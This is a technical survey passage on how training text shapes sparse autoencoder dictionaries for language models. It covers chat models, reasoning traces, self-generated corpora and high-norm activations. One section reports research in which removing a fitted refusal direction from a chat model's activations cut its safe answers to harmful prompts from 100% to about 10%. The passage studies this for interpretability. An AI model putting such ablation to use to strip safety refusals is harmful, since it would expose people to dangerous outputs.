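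For comparison, they trained SAEs directly on the chat models with 500 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M. These SAEs explained about 9 percentage points more of the variance than the transferred SAEs did, despite having a quarter of the training text. But the two sets of SAEs differed in both model and corpus, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference. Training an SAE on each base model's activations for conversations would have helped to separate the two effects.

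The case for drift also needs evidence that the two models' activations really differ. If they were nearly identical, any SAE would transfer. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same SlimPajama tokens and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Depending on the layer, this was about 13% to 17% of tokens. On these, they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

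explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

with both the top and the bottom averaged over tokens. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Different latents were also active for the two models. The number of shared active latents, divided by the number active for either model, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents for each model, that means they shared between about 18 and 67.

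These results show that the SAE can describe many of the changed activations with latents it already has, but they are weaker evidence that the chat model has no important new features. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2. An SAE that missed 14% of the chat activation's squared length would then have an explained ratio of 0.7, and the missing 14% could include features that only the chat model has. The overlap also lacks a baseline. A change of the same size unrelated to chat training might switch the active latents just as much.

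Galichin and colleagues cite a crosscoder study that found concepts specific to the fine-tuned model, such as tool use and apologies.

### Refusal in a general dictionary

Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild the refusal direction, this time in Gemma 2 2B. They used the SAE trained on the base model with SlimPajama and chose the latents whose average strength rose most on harmful requests. They made this choice twice, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. They then fitted non-negative weights to the chosen decoder directions. The table gives the cosine similarity between the result and the true direction:

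| Number of latents | Chosen with base activations | Chosen with chat activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

By the earlier formula, a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about 26% of the direction's squared length. But 64 random directions in a model of this size would reach about 0.17 at best, so the dictionary contains relevant directions, though not a compact description of refusal.

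The partial match was enough to change the model's behaviour. Galichin and colleagues removed the fitted direction from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts. When they fitted the direction with 64 latents chosen from the chat model, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, the same drop as when they removed the true refusal direction. When they used latents chosen from the base model, about 70% of answers stayed safe. Adding the direction fitted with the chat-model latents made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests they tested, while adding the one fitted with the base-model latents had almost no effect.

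Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training gave existing features a new role. But some of the difference between the two sets could come from prompt formatting, because the chat model's activations came from the end of its chat template and the base model's came from the line break after a plain instruction. The 2024 experiment avoided this problem by using the same chat format for both models.

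The fitting step also requires knowing the refusal direction in advance, because the weights come from a least-squares fit to it. The intervention therefore shows that the dictionary can express much of what matters about refusal, but not that a researcher who had only the list of latents would find the same combination.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two claims are mostly compatible, because one is about what the model represents and the other is about which latents an SAE learns from a given text. A base model can already have a direction that later becomes important for refusal, while an SAE trained on web text has no latent for it because the direction is seldom active in that text. The 2024 experiment supports both claims. An SAE trained on the base model learned a good refusal latent, as feature drift would predict, but only when its training text contained conversations.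 Galichin and colleagues cite that experiment in support of their account.

The difference in average scores is also smaller than it seems. Galichin and colleagues describe a loss of 7 to 9 points as effective transfer. In the 2024 experiment, the Pile SAE scored only about 6 points lower than the chat SAE on conversations, yet it represented refusal poorly.

Galichin and colleagues suggest monitoring how existing features drift during fine-tuning, as well as searching for new ones. This works only for features that the dictionary contains. Their own SlimPajama dictionary described refusal incompletely even with 64 latents, so someone monitoring only a few latents could miss much of the change. They also trained SAEs on conversations for the same Gemma model but did not use them in the refusal test. Repeating the test with those SAEs, and with one trained on the base model's activations on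 conversations, would show whether the 2024 result holds for a larger model and a different SAE design.

Lieberum and colleagues give another reason to consider the model separately from the SAE's training text. For Gemma Scope, they trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using the same pretraining documents as for the base model but with chat formatting around them. They had the chat model answer 1,024 prompts and tested both these SAEs and the base-model SAEs on the answers. The base-model SAEs raised the chat model's cross-entropy only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did.

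Changing the model made little difference to next-token prediction, which people sometimes describe as evidence that general dictionaries work on chat models. But neither set of SAEs was trained on conversations, so the comparison cannot measure how much training on them would have helped.

The base-model SAEs did relatively worse on unexplained variance than on cross-entropy. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mainly reweights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, cross-entropy would be a poor way to check whether a dictionary covers the new features.

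### What released dictionaries train on

Training a full set of SAEs is expensive, so most researchers use one that somebody else has released. They then inherit its training text, even if their own work is about something else. The main public releases made different choices:

| Release | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, mostly base | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data |
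| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, base and chat | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, then conversations for the chat models |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Six base models and one chat model from Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3 chat models | FineWeb-Edu |
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | Chat model | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

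Pretraining-style text is the natural choice for a general-purpose dictionary because it covers much of what the model learned, but outsiders often can't check what it contains. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't break down its data by source, so a user who can't find a latent for some programming error can't tell whether the corpus included any examples of that error.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* trains its SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages that anyone can download. This text doesn't match the models' purpose, which is to answer users. The evaluation text also comes from FineWeb-Edu, so the reported reconstruction scores don't measure how well the SAEs handle conversations.

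These SAEs nevertheless produced latents that could push the Qwen3 models towards refusing. The test differed from the one used in 2024, so this may not be a counterexample to the earlier result. The search for latents used the reply tokens of an example refusal, which began with an apology. The evaluation then counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A latent for apologetic language could do well on both steps, and ordinary web pages contain plenty of apologies. The 2024 experiment instead looked for a direction that is present before the reply begins.

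Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, chose the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations for Llama 3 8B after trying several combinations of datasets. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) reports that these conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications. This agrees with the refusal experiment, but Goodfire was reporting on its own product, and "effective" could mean many things. Goodfire later used the same conversations for an SAE on the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B.

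Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents, including dead ones, from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B before release. It traced the harmful latents to parts of the chat data.

Gemma Scope 2 combines the two approaches by training SAEs first on pretraining-style text and then on conversations. McDougall and colleagues took the users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations. They started from the base-model SAEs because earlier work had found that few latents needed replacing when an SAE moved to a chat model, and because the existing latents made training faster and sparsity more stable. This also lets researchers compare the two versions of each SAE directly.

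Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists a greater focus on chat models among the main changes from the first release. Every base-model SAE now has a version for the corresponding chat model. This makes Gemma Scope 2 convenient for repeating the refusal test, although the SAEs in each pair differ in both model and training text.

Existing releases are generally poorly suited to comparing corpora because they tend to differ in several ways at once. For example, *Qwen-Scope* and the FineWeb-Edu release both cover Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, but *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK SAEs on the base models, while the FineWeb-Edu release uses JumpReLU SAEs on the chat models. If their latents for some concept differed, the training text would be only one of several possible causes.

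The choice between web corpora probably matters less than the choice between web pages and conversations, but it still has an effect. In experiments on GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on one web corpus handled other web corpora fairly well, though their squared error was two to three times higher than on their own text. SAEs trained on TinyStories did much worse on the other datasets, as we might expect from simple stories with a small vocabulary. Anyone who wants to reproduce a dictionary therefore needs to know which web corpus it was trained on.

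### Adding code to the mixture

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of adding code to an SAE's training mixture. Such a test would train otherwise identical SAEs on the same model with different shares of code, then measure what each gained on code and lost on other text. Many SAEs were trained on some code, since the Pile contains it, but results from a single mixture can't show what the code contributed.

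The nearest evidence is the earlier comparison by Koriagin and colleagues, in which the Python SAE explained more variance than the SAEs for web pages and mathematical text. But they tested each SAE only on its own kind of text, so the Python SAE may have done better because Python is easier to reconstruct. The comparison doesn't show how poorly an SAE trained on web pages reconstructs Python, or how much Python would have to be added to its training text for it to match the Python SAE.

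Lieberum and colleagues varied the test text instead, running the Gemma Scope SAEs on different parts of the Pile and measuring the increase in the model's cross-entropy. The SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of mathematical problems, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs trained mostly on English.

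The difficulty of the text for any SAE and the contents of the training corpus are both plausible explanations. Code is also highly regular, so a good average score on it would be weak evidence that a dictionary covers programming concepts well.

By the frequency argument, a small share of code should be enough for an SAE to learn common elements such as brackets, indentation and function definitions. Rarer concepts need more code. Suppose a particular security flaw appears once per 100,000 tokens of code and never in web text. If code makes up 5% of the corpus, the flaw appears once per 2 million tokens, so under the rule from the Claude SAEs it has an even chance of getting a latent in an SAE with about 2 million alive latents. If code makes up half the corpus, an SAE with about 200,000 alive latents would give it the same chance. But raising the share of code from 5% to 50% would also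 make every concept found only in web text about 47% less frequent.

An experiment could train SAEs on text with 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% code, keeping the total number of tokens fixed because adding code to a web corpus would also lengthen training, which changes a dictionary by itself. Each mixture would need at least two seeds, and the SAEs should have similar L0 when researchers compare their reconstructions. Researchers should also list programming concepts that the model demonstrably understands, from common syntax to rare bugs. Counting how many of these have a latent at each code share would show where extra code stops helping, and a similar count for web concepts would show how many lose their latents as the share of code rises.

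## Training on model-generated text and reasoning traces

Most of the corpora described so far are human-written, but a language model can also generate some or all of the text. Gemma models generated the replies in Gemma Scope 2's conversations, and *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs only on text generated by the model under study.

Cho and colleagues worry that outside text may be beyond what a model can handle, either because its pretraining data contained nothing similar or because the text is too complex. An SAE trained on such text still has to reconstruct the activations, so some of its latents may describe quirks of the dataset instead of anything the model has learned. They call these latents "fake features". For example, if an SAE for a base model that has never learned to follow instructions is trained on thousands of prompts with the same template, a latent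 for the template would lower the loss even if the model doesn't use it. Text that the model generates should stay within what it can handle. It is also a rough substitute for pretraining data that developers such as Meta don't publish.

### From the start token to two SAEs

Generation begins with only the start-of-text token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program samples one from those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the text is complete. Since no prompt sets a subject, the text reflects what the model tends to produce by default.

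Cho and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 100 million tokens of this text, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had 12,288 to 18,432 latents and covered one layer of each model, usually about three quarters of the way through. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on each corpus, and used the same seeds and settings for the web and instruction datasets.

The shared feature ratio is the share of latents that the two training seeds have in common, found by matching decoder directions one-to-one with the usual threshold of 0.7. The "fake feature ratio" is the share of latents that activate on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens.

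The generated text included at least 93% of each model's vocabulary, but only 0.4% of the possible tokens ever appeared as the first token of Gemma's texts. Cho and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety in first tokens made their SAEs worse, and suggest sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

A bigger problem is that unprompted sampling doesn't oversample rare concepts. If the model has learned its pretraining distribution well, a concept that appears once per 10 million tokens of pretraining text will appear about ten times in 100 million generated tokens. Unprompted sampling would also seldom produce text like the end of a harmful request, which was so important for finding refusal latents.

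### Stability against instruction data and web text

The first comparison used two Pythia base models and three instruction datasets. Pythia's developers published its pretraining data, and the models had no instruction training, so these datasets should be unfamiliar to them. The table gives the share of latents that the two seeds had in common:

| SAE training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
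|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| The other Pythia model's output | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Self-generated text ranked first for both models, but on Pythia 1.4B it beat Alpaca by only about ten latents out of 14,336. It beat FLAN by much more, 10 points on the smaller model and 16 on the larger.

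Cho and colleagues interpret the second row as further evidence that unfamiliar text makes SAEs less stable, but the result fits that explanation poorly. The two Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the smaller model's output should be much more familiar to the larger one than Alpaca's instructions. Yet it lowered stability almost as much as Alpaca did. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of six or seven points could be partly noise.

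Against web text, self-generated text usually did worse:

| Model | Own output | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The only win was over FineWeb on GPT-2, by half a point. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models learned and that little of it is out of distribution for them. That is plausible, but if it is right, there is little reason to avoid web text when training a general dictionary.

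The low figures for the larger models may be due more to short training than to the text. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their latents under a stricter definition, despite being eight times as wide. An SAE's latents may still be far from stable after only 150 million training tokens.

Self-generated text did better on some other measures. When SAE reconstructions replaced the real activations, SAEs trained on the models' own text preserved the models' predictions better than those trained on FineWeb, and about as well as those trained on the Pile. Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on reconstructed activations for three tasks and six models. The self-generated corpus gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, including all six for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Many of the margins were tiny, such as 68.89% against 68.88%.

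### Whether activity on random tokens makes a latent fake

The fake feature ratio was lower with self-generated text than with either web corpus in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which Cho and colleagues attribute to their pretraining on the Pile. The ratios were below 1% everywhere, so it helps to convert them into average numbers of latents per SAE:

| Model | Own output | The Pile | FineWeb |
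|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 54 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 87.5 | 90 |

For GPT-2, the improvement over the Pile is half a latent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference is larger, but still only about 20 of 16,384 latents. Even if all 68 flagged latents were fake, they could not account for the nearly 15,000 latents with no counterpart in the SAE trained with the other seed.

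The 10% threshold also selects for latents that are active very often. A TopK SAE activates k latents on each token, so the activation frequencies of all its latents add up to at most k, and no more than 10 times k latents can exceed 10%. The Llama 3.1 8B SAEs have 16,384 latents and a k of 80, so at most 800 of their latents can exceed the threshold, whatever text they trained on. The average latent is active on about 0.5% of tokens.

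A latent can be active on random tokens and still be faithful to the model. The model computes activations for these tokens too, and it may represent a token's position or the fact that the text makes no sense. The measure would count a latent that captured either property as fake. The latent for an instruction template in the earlier example would probably be inactive on random tokens, so the measure would not count it as fake, even though it is the sort of latent that the argument warns about.

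Calling a latent fake means claiming that the model does not use its direction. A more direct test would be to remove that direction and check whether the model's predictions change. Cho and colleagues did not examine or remove the flagged latents, so the lower ratio shows only that their SAEs had slightly fewer of these very active latents.

### SAEs trained on reasoning traces

Reasoning models generate a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The frequency argument gives a reason to train sparse autoencoders on these traces, because they often include false starts and corrections, while a web page about a mathematical problem usually presents the finished solution.

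Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), they were the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. Goodfire trained one on a custom set of general reasoning problems, which it also published, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large mathematical dataset. It first uploaded the wrong version of the general reasoning SAE, so comparisons based on early downloads may use the wrong file.

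The general SAE had latents for behaviour such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. Strengthening a latent labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened the model's thinking. Goodfire also observed that the active latents changed sharply from the prompt to the trace and again from the trace to the answer. An SAE trained only on questions and finished answers could therefore miss much of what happens in the trace. But the release had no matching SAE trained on ordinary text, so it doesn't show which latents depended on the reasoning data.

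Reasoning traces repeat certain phrases. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire could not steer the model effectively until the model had finished its stock opening. An SAE trained on a corpus full of such phrases may well learn latents for the phrases themselves.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning it on R1's output. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a billion tokens, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of R1's traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The smaller model did not write these traces, but they resemble what distillation taught it to produce.

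To find latents for reasoning, Galichin and colleagues chose ten words that are much more common in R1's traces than in ordinary solutions and that suggest hesitation or reconsideration. They scored each latent by its activity near those words:

ReasonScore = (share of activity near the words) · H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

Each share is the latent's average strength divided by the total for all latents. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all of them equally. A latent that responds equally to two of the words has an H of 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43% of its value. The score therefore favours latents that respond to all ten words, but it doesn't distinguish latents that track reasoning from those that track only the words.

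Of the 200 highest-scoring latents, 46 seemed on manual inspection to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Strengthening some of them made traces longer and improved results. Strengthening the best one raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. Gains on the 500-problem MATH-500 test were at most 2.2 percentage points.

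### Separating the traces from the model

Galichin and colleagues then applied Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise method, starting from an SAE trained on the original Llama-3.1 8B and web text. At each stage, they counted how many of the earlier latents had a match at the 0.7 threshold:

| Model and text | Match among the 46 latents | Match among all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, web text | 0% | 6% |
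| Reasoning model, web text | 0% | 9% |
| Original model, reasoning data | 4% | 17% |
| Both changes, data first | 60% | 78% |
| Both changes, model first | 51% | 73% |

Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model for refusal in Qwen. Here, changing only one of them produced at most two of the 46 latents, while changing both produced about half. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the latents emerge only after reasoning training. If so, an SAE trained on a web corpus would miss them even if its activations came from the reasoning-trained model.

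But the comparison favours the last two rows. The 46 latents came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model with reasoning data, so any SAE trained under those conditions should match them better, whatever the latents represent. A control group of latents unrelated to reasoning would help test this. If their matches also rose from almost none to about half, the result would not be specific to reasoning latents. Fine-tuning could also have rotated an existing feature enough to bring the cosine below 0.7, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

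Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence for new features in distilled models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They identified categories of reasoning by training very small SAEs on each model's own traces, then steered base models to reason in the same ways. Steering recovered about 76% of the performance gap between base models and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for distilled models. They infer that distillation adds new mechanisms, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use the ones it already has. A general dictionary for the base model might therefore be more useful for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning than for distilled ones.

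These small SAEs were also very stable across seeds. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations in each sentence and trained an SAE with 15 latents on five seeds. On average, 93.3% of latents matched between two runs. That is far above the figures for SAEs trained on self-generated text in *FaithfulSAE*, but a dictionary this small is likely to vary little between runs whatever the text, so the result isn't evidence that the training text made the features more stable.

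### With and without the thinking

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied the effect of reasoning traces by removing them while keeping the model and problems the same. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 work on problems from DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 mathematical problems. The model either reasoned as usual or, with its thinking section kept empty, went straight to the solution. They trained a separate TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on each kind of text.

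The latent with the highest total activity in the thinking SAE responded to intermediate calculations and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, let's see". The top latent in the other SAE responded mainly to LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Cheng and colleagues also found that on easy problems, a single latent accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations in thinking mode, compared with 37 in the other mode. They conclude that thinking relies on a few very active features, while direct answers draw on a wider set.

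The two SAEs differed in more than their text, however:

| | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 108 million | 65 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 3 |
| Approximate training steps | 422,000 | 1.5 million |

The SAE without traces was trained on less text but for about 3.6 times as many steps, at the same learning rate and with much noisier batches. These settings could affect how much activity is concentrated in a few latents. The study also used only one seed for each mode.

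Some of the contrast comes from the text itself. A direct solution contains more formulas, so an active LaTeX latent is unsurprising and doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes the answer differently. Running both SAEs on both kinds of text would show which differences come from the SAEs and which come from the text.

Cheng and colleagues tested three thinking latents by suppressing each one while the model reasoned. Outputs became more repetitive and two to six times as long, and the model almost stopped putting its final answer in the expected box. They interpret this as evidence that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features. But these were the three latents with the most total activity on the easy problems, and removing such a large part of the activation might disrupt any kind of writing. Suppressing equally active latents with no apparent link to reasoning would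 have been a useful control.

### Whether the latents track reasoning or its vocabulary

A latent active on the word "wait" would separate reasoning traces from web pages very well, but it would also be active in "Please wait by the entrance". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested how many supposed reasoning latents respond to particular words rather than to reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026).

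They first explain why sparse training might favour such latents. Suppose a trace contains a cue word, which adds a vector of strength 5 in one direction, and the reasoning adds another vector of strength 5 that varies across 100 directions. With λ at 2, an L1 penalty sets any component weaker than 1 to zero, by the same calculation as for rare concepts. The cue keeps a strength of 4. The reasoning has a typical strength of only 0.5 in each direction, so about 95 of the 100 components vanish, and the latents recover about 1% of its squared strength. This happens even if the dictionary has a perfect latent for every direction.

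The example assumes that reasoning has no compact direction of its own, which is part of what needs testing. If that assumption is right, adding more traces would not help much, because the word and the reasoning would still appear together. A corpus might have to include examples of backtracking without the usual words, and of those words used for other purposes.

Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning text with 1,000 from the Pile, each 64 tokens long. The reasoning text came from two sets of traces, one on hard mathematics and one on general questions. For each SAE, they selected the 100 latents whose peak activity differed most between the two kinds of text. They took the tokens that most activated each latent and inserted a few into the Pile text, for example by putting three at the front.

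The study measured the effect with Cohen's d, the change in average activity divided by its standard deviation. A latent counted as token-sensitive if d reached 0.2, a small effect, and the effect counted as large if d reached 0.8. In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 and the distilled Llama, between 45% and 90% of latents were token-sensitive, and between 23% and 66% showed a large effect. Latents in Gemma 2 were less sensitive, and at most 8% showed a large effect.

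The tests included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained on conversations and traces. Ma and colleagues also tested SAEs trained on web text from Llama Scope, a public release for the original Llama-3.1 8B:

| SAE | Training text | Token-sensitive, mathematics | Token-sensitive, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues, distilled Llama 8B | Conversations and traces | 77% | 59% |
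| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1 8B | Web text | 83% | 67% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | Pretraining-style text | 46% | 43% |

Training on traces did not eliminate the problem. The first SAE's slightly lower figures may not be due to its corpus, since the two Llama SAEs also differ in model, layer and width, and the Gemma SAE, which was not trained on traces, scored even lower.

Latents that passed the token test went through a harder test, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation for each latent, then wrote text without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the latent's activity reached half its maximum on the original reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if activity was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each.

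None of the 248 latents in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook. The 248 included 40 latents from the SAE trained on traces. Ma and colleagues chose those 40 by a different method from ReasonScore, so they did not directly test the 46 latents that Galichin's group had selected.

None of the 248 latents passed, but the test was very strict. Few latents of any kind might pass ten rounds of deliberate searching for counterexamples, and the study did not test a well-understood latent, such as one for a famous landmark, for comparison. Inserting "wait" into a passage could also make the model briefly represent a change of mind, in which case a reasoning latent should activate. Ma and colleagues say their results do not rule out reasoning spread across many latents, or latents that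 mix a cue with some part of the reasoning.

The two groups also got different results from steering. Ma and colleagues strengthened three latents in Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy on the AIME stayed the same for one and fell for the other two. They argue that even a successful intervention would prove little, because making a model write "wait" more often can lead it to check its work. The conference version of Galichin and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, does not address the test.

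Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a reply in September, in *Beyond Token Scale*. They accept that latents can follow surface cues, and attribute this to reconstructing one token at a time. They instead average the activations over a span of 32 to 512 tokens and train the SAE to reconstruct the average. In a 64-token span, if "wait" adds a strength of 5 on one token, it adds only about 0.08 to the average, while a backtracking feature active at strength 1 throughout still adds 1.

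Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on the same billion tokens of the Pile, using a Qwen3.5 base model. After they removed the cue words from reasoning text, the SAE trained on averages still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The corpus cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for all three. The result suggests that an SAE can learn something useful about backtracking without training on a reasoning model's traces, at least when the base model already represents backtracking.

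## Special tokens, attention sinks and high-norm activations

A few tokens can add as much to the training loss as thousands of others, because language models compute enormous activations for them. The first token of a text is usually one of these, whatever the token is. The frequency argument leaves out this effect because it treats every token as equal in the loss.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied extremely large values in the activations of LLaMA2-7B and other models. They call a number a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median or more. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest number in any activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A vector of 4,096 numbers with that median has a norm (length) of roughly 20, so the activation with the largest number was over 100 times longer than usual. The huge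 numbers appeared in only two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral, another open model, they also appeared on words such as "and" and "of".

These activation values barely depend on the text, but the model performs much worse without them. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five standard tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values changed almost nothing.

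The same tokens are usually attention sinks, which means that later tokens attend heavily to them regardless of their meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the large activations to one or two early steps of the model. The residual stream then carries them forward until a late step cancels them. Changing how the model normalises its activations could suppress the large activations while leaving the sinks in place, so a filter based on norm may miss some sinks.

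Newer models vary widely, as Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*:

| Model | Largest number | Median on the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.4 |

Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 met the 2024 definition. Redesigning attention may not remove the problem. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss, but the first token still acted as a sink in several attention heads.

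### How one token can dominate training

If an SAE's error is a fixed fraction of each activation's norm, its squared error grows with the square of the norm. A token with 50 times the usual norm then adds as much to the loss as 2,500 ordinary tokens. One such token accounts for 2,500/2,627 of the loss, or 95%, in a 128-token window, and 71% in a 1,024-token window.

This also makes training unstable. With 2,048-token windows, a shuffled batch of 4,096 activations contains two of these tokens on average. About one batch in seven has none, and about one in seven has four or more, which more than triples the loss. *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations with extreme norms for this reason.

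The imbalance shrinks during training, because a nearly constant activation is easy to learn. But it can still leave a misleading score and some odd latents, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on ten models, using WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens, and measured how much of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

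If w is PC1's share of the variance, the usual score combines two errors:

unexplained variance = w · (share unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) · (share unexplained elsewhere)

For Qwen2.5 7B, w was about 99.89%. The SAE reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. That was only 0.04% of the total variance, so the SAE scored 99.96% on explained variance. The spatial reasoning study described earlier reported over 99.6% for the same model, and its scores may be high for the same reason.

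### Latents that share one direction

An SAE could reconstruct PC1 with one latent, but TopK SAEs often use dozens. Suppose PC1 points east and an activation has a strength of 100 along it. One latent pointing east can reconstruct this. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a strength of about 83, can also reconstruct it, because their north and south parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favour either solution. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its total strength is 100 instead of 167.

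The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents, about 1% of the live latents, which is too few to displace many tail concepts. But on high-norm tokens in three of the models, they made up about 63 of the 64 active latents.

They also distort rankings of which latents matter. Removing one latent from our pair leaves (50, −67), so the reconstruction loses half its eastward strength and gains a large southward error. The model's predictions get much worse, which makes the latent look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A researcher comparing the most important latents of SAEs trained on two corpora could easily mistake these differences between seeds for an effect of the text.

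Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95% and barely changed L0 or reconstruction. But high-norm tokens explain little of the disagreement between whole dictionaries. Even after a correction for PC1, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match.

### Dropping tokens by position

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token's activation. A model that processes text from left to right computes this activation from the first token alone. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's activation is always the same, so dropping it loses no information about the text.

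Whether this is enough depends on the model. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance with different tokens left out:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
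| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping one position nearly solves the problem for Llama, but only if the text begins with Llama's start token. Without it, other tokens apparently take over its role. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, most of the effect remains after both exclusions. Two pipelines that "drop the first token" can therefore train on very different activations.

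### Filtering by norm

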